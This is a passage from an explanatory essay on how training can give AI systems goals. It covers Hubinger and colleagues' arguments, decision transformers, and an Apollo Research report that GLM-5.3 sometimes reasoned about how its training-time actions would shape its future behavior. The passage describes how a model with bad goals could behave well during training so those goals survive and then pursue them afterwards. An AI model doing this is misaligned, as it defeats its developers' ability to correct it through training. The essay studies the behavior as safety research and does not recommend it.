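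Hubinger and colleagues give two reasons why training might favor a goal. First, a network that predicts people must already contain some machinery for pursuing goals, because people pursue them. Further training could remove the rest of the prediction and leave that machinery to determine the network's own actions. The second reason is simplicity. A request in a prompt takes up no space in the weights, but a network trained to behave in a certain way must store the request there. A detailed description of a helpful agent might take up more space than a simple goal combined with the ability to work out what earns reward.

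An explicit target return avoids the second problem as long as the network still depends on it. Retraining the network until the target no longer matters removes that advantage. Hubinger and colleagues also expect training on outputs selected for high reward to have essentially the same effect as ordinary reinforcement learning, so a decision transformer isn't guaranteed to be safe just because it only learns to predict actions. They suggest mixing in the original prediction task or penalizing distance from the original model, and they consider it plausible but uncertain that a fine-tuned model remains a predictor.

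### A language model that considers its own training

The nearest recent evidence about concern for later training comes from a language model. While reading transcripts of routine tests at the safety lab Apollo Research, Højmark and Newman (2026, *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*) noticed that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned that a bad action now could be reinforced and make similar actions more likely later. When choosing what to do, it sometimes considered what kind of agent it wanted to be in future situations. Nobody had prompted it to do this, and the tests didn't mention training or future models.

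Højmark and Newman call this "update-aware reasoning". A model with bad goals could use it to behave well during training, so that training doesn't change those goals, and pursue them afterwards. In their examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted.

Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the habit grew out of reinforcement learning, during which the model learned to seek reward and to reason at length about how it was being tested. OpenAI has described similarly elaborate reasoning in some scenarios by the end of reinforcement learning aimed at improving a model's capabilities. Confirming the guess about GLM-5.3 would require tracking the model's reasoning throughout training.

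GLM-5.3 isn't a return-conditioned agent, so its behavior shows only what training can produce in general. It also reasoned about protecting a goal only occasionally, and a model that writes about protecting a goal may not reliably act to protect it. The Multi-Game Decision Transformer can't reason this way, but a language model that took a target return as an input might, particularly if its developers kept training it on its own best results.
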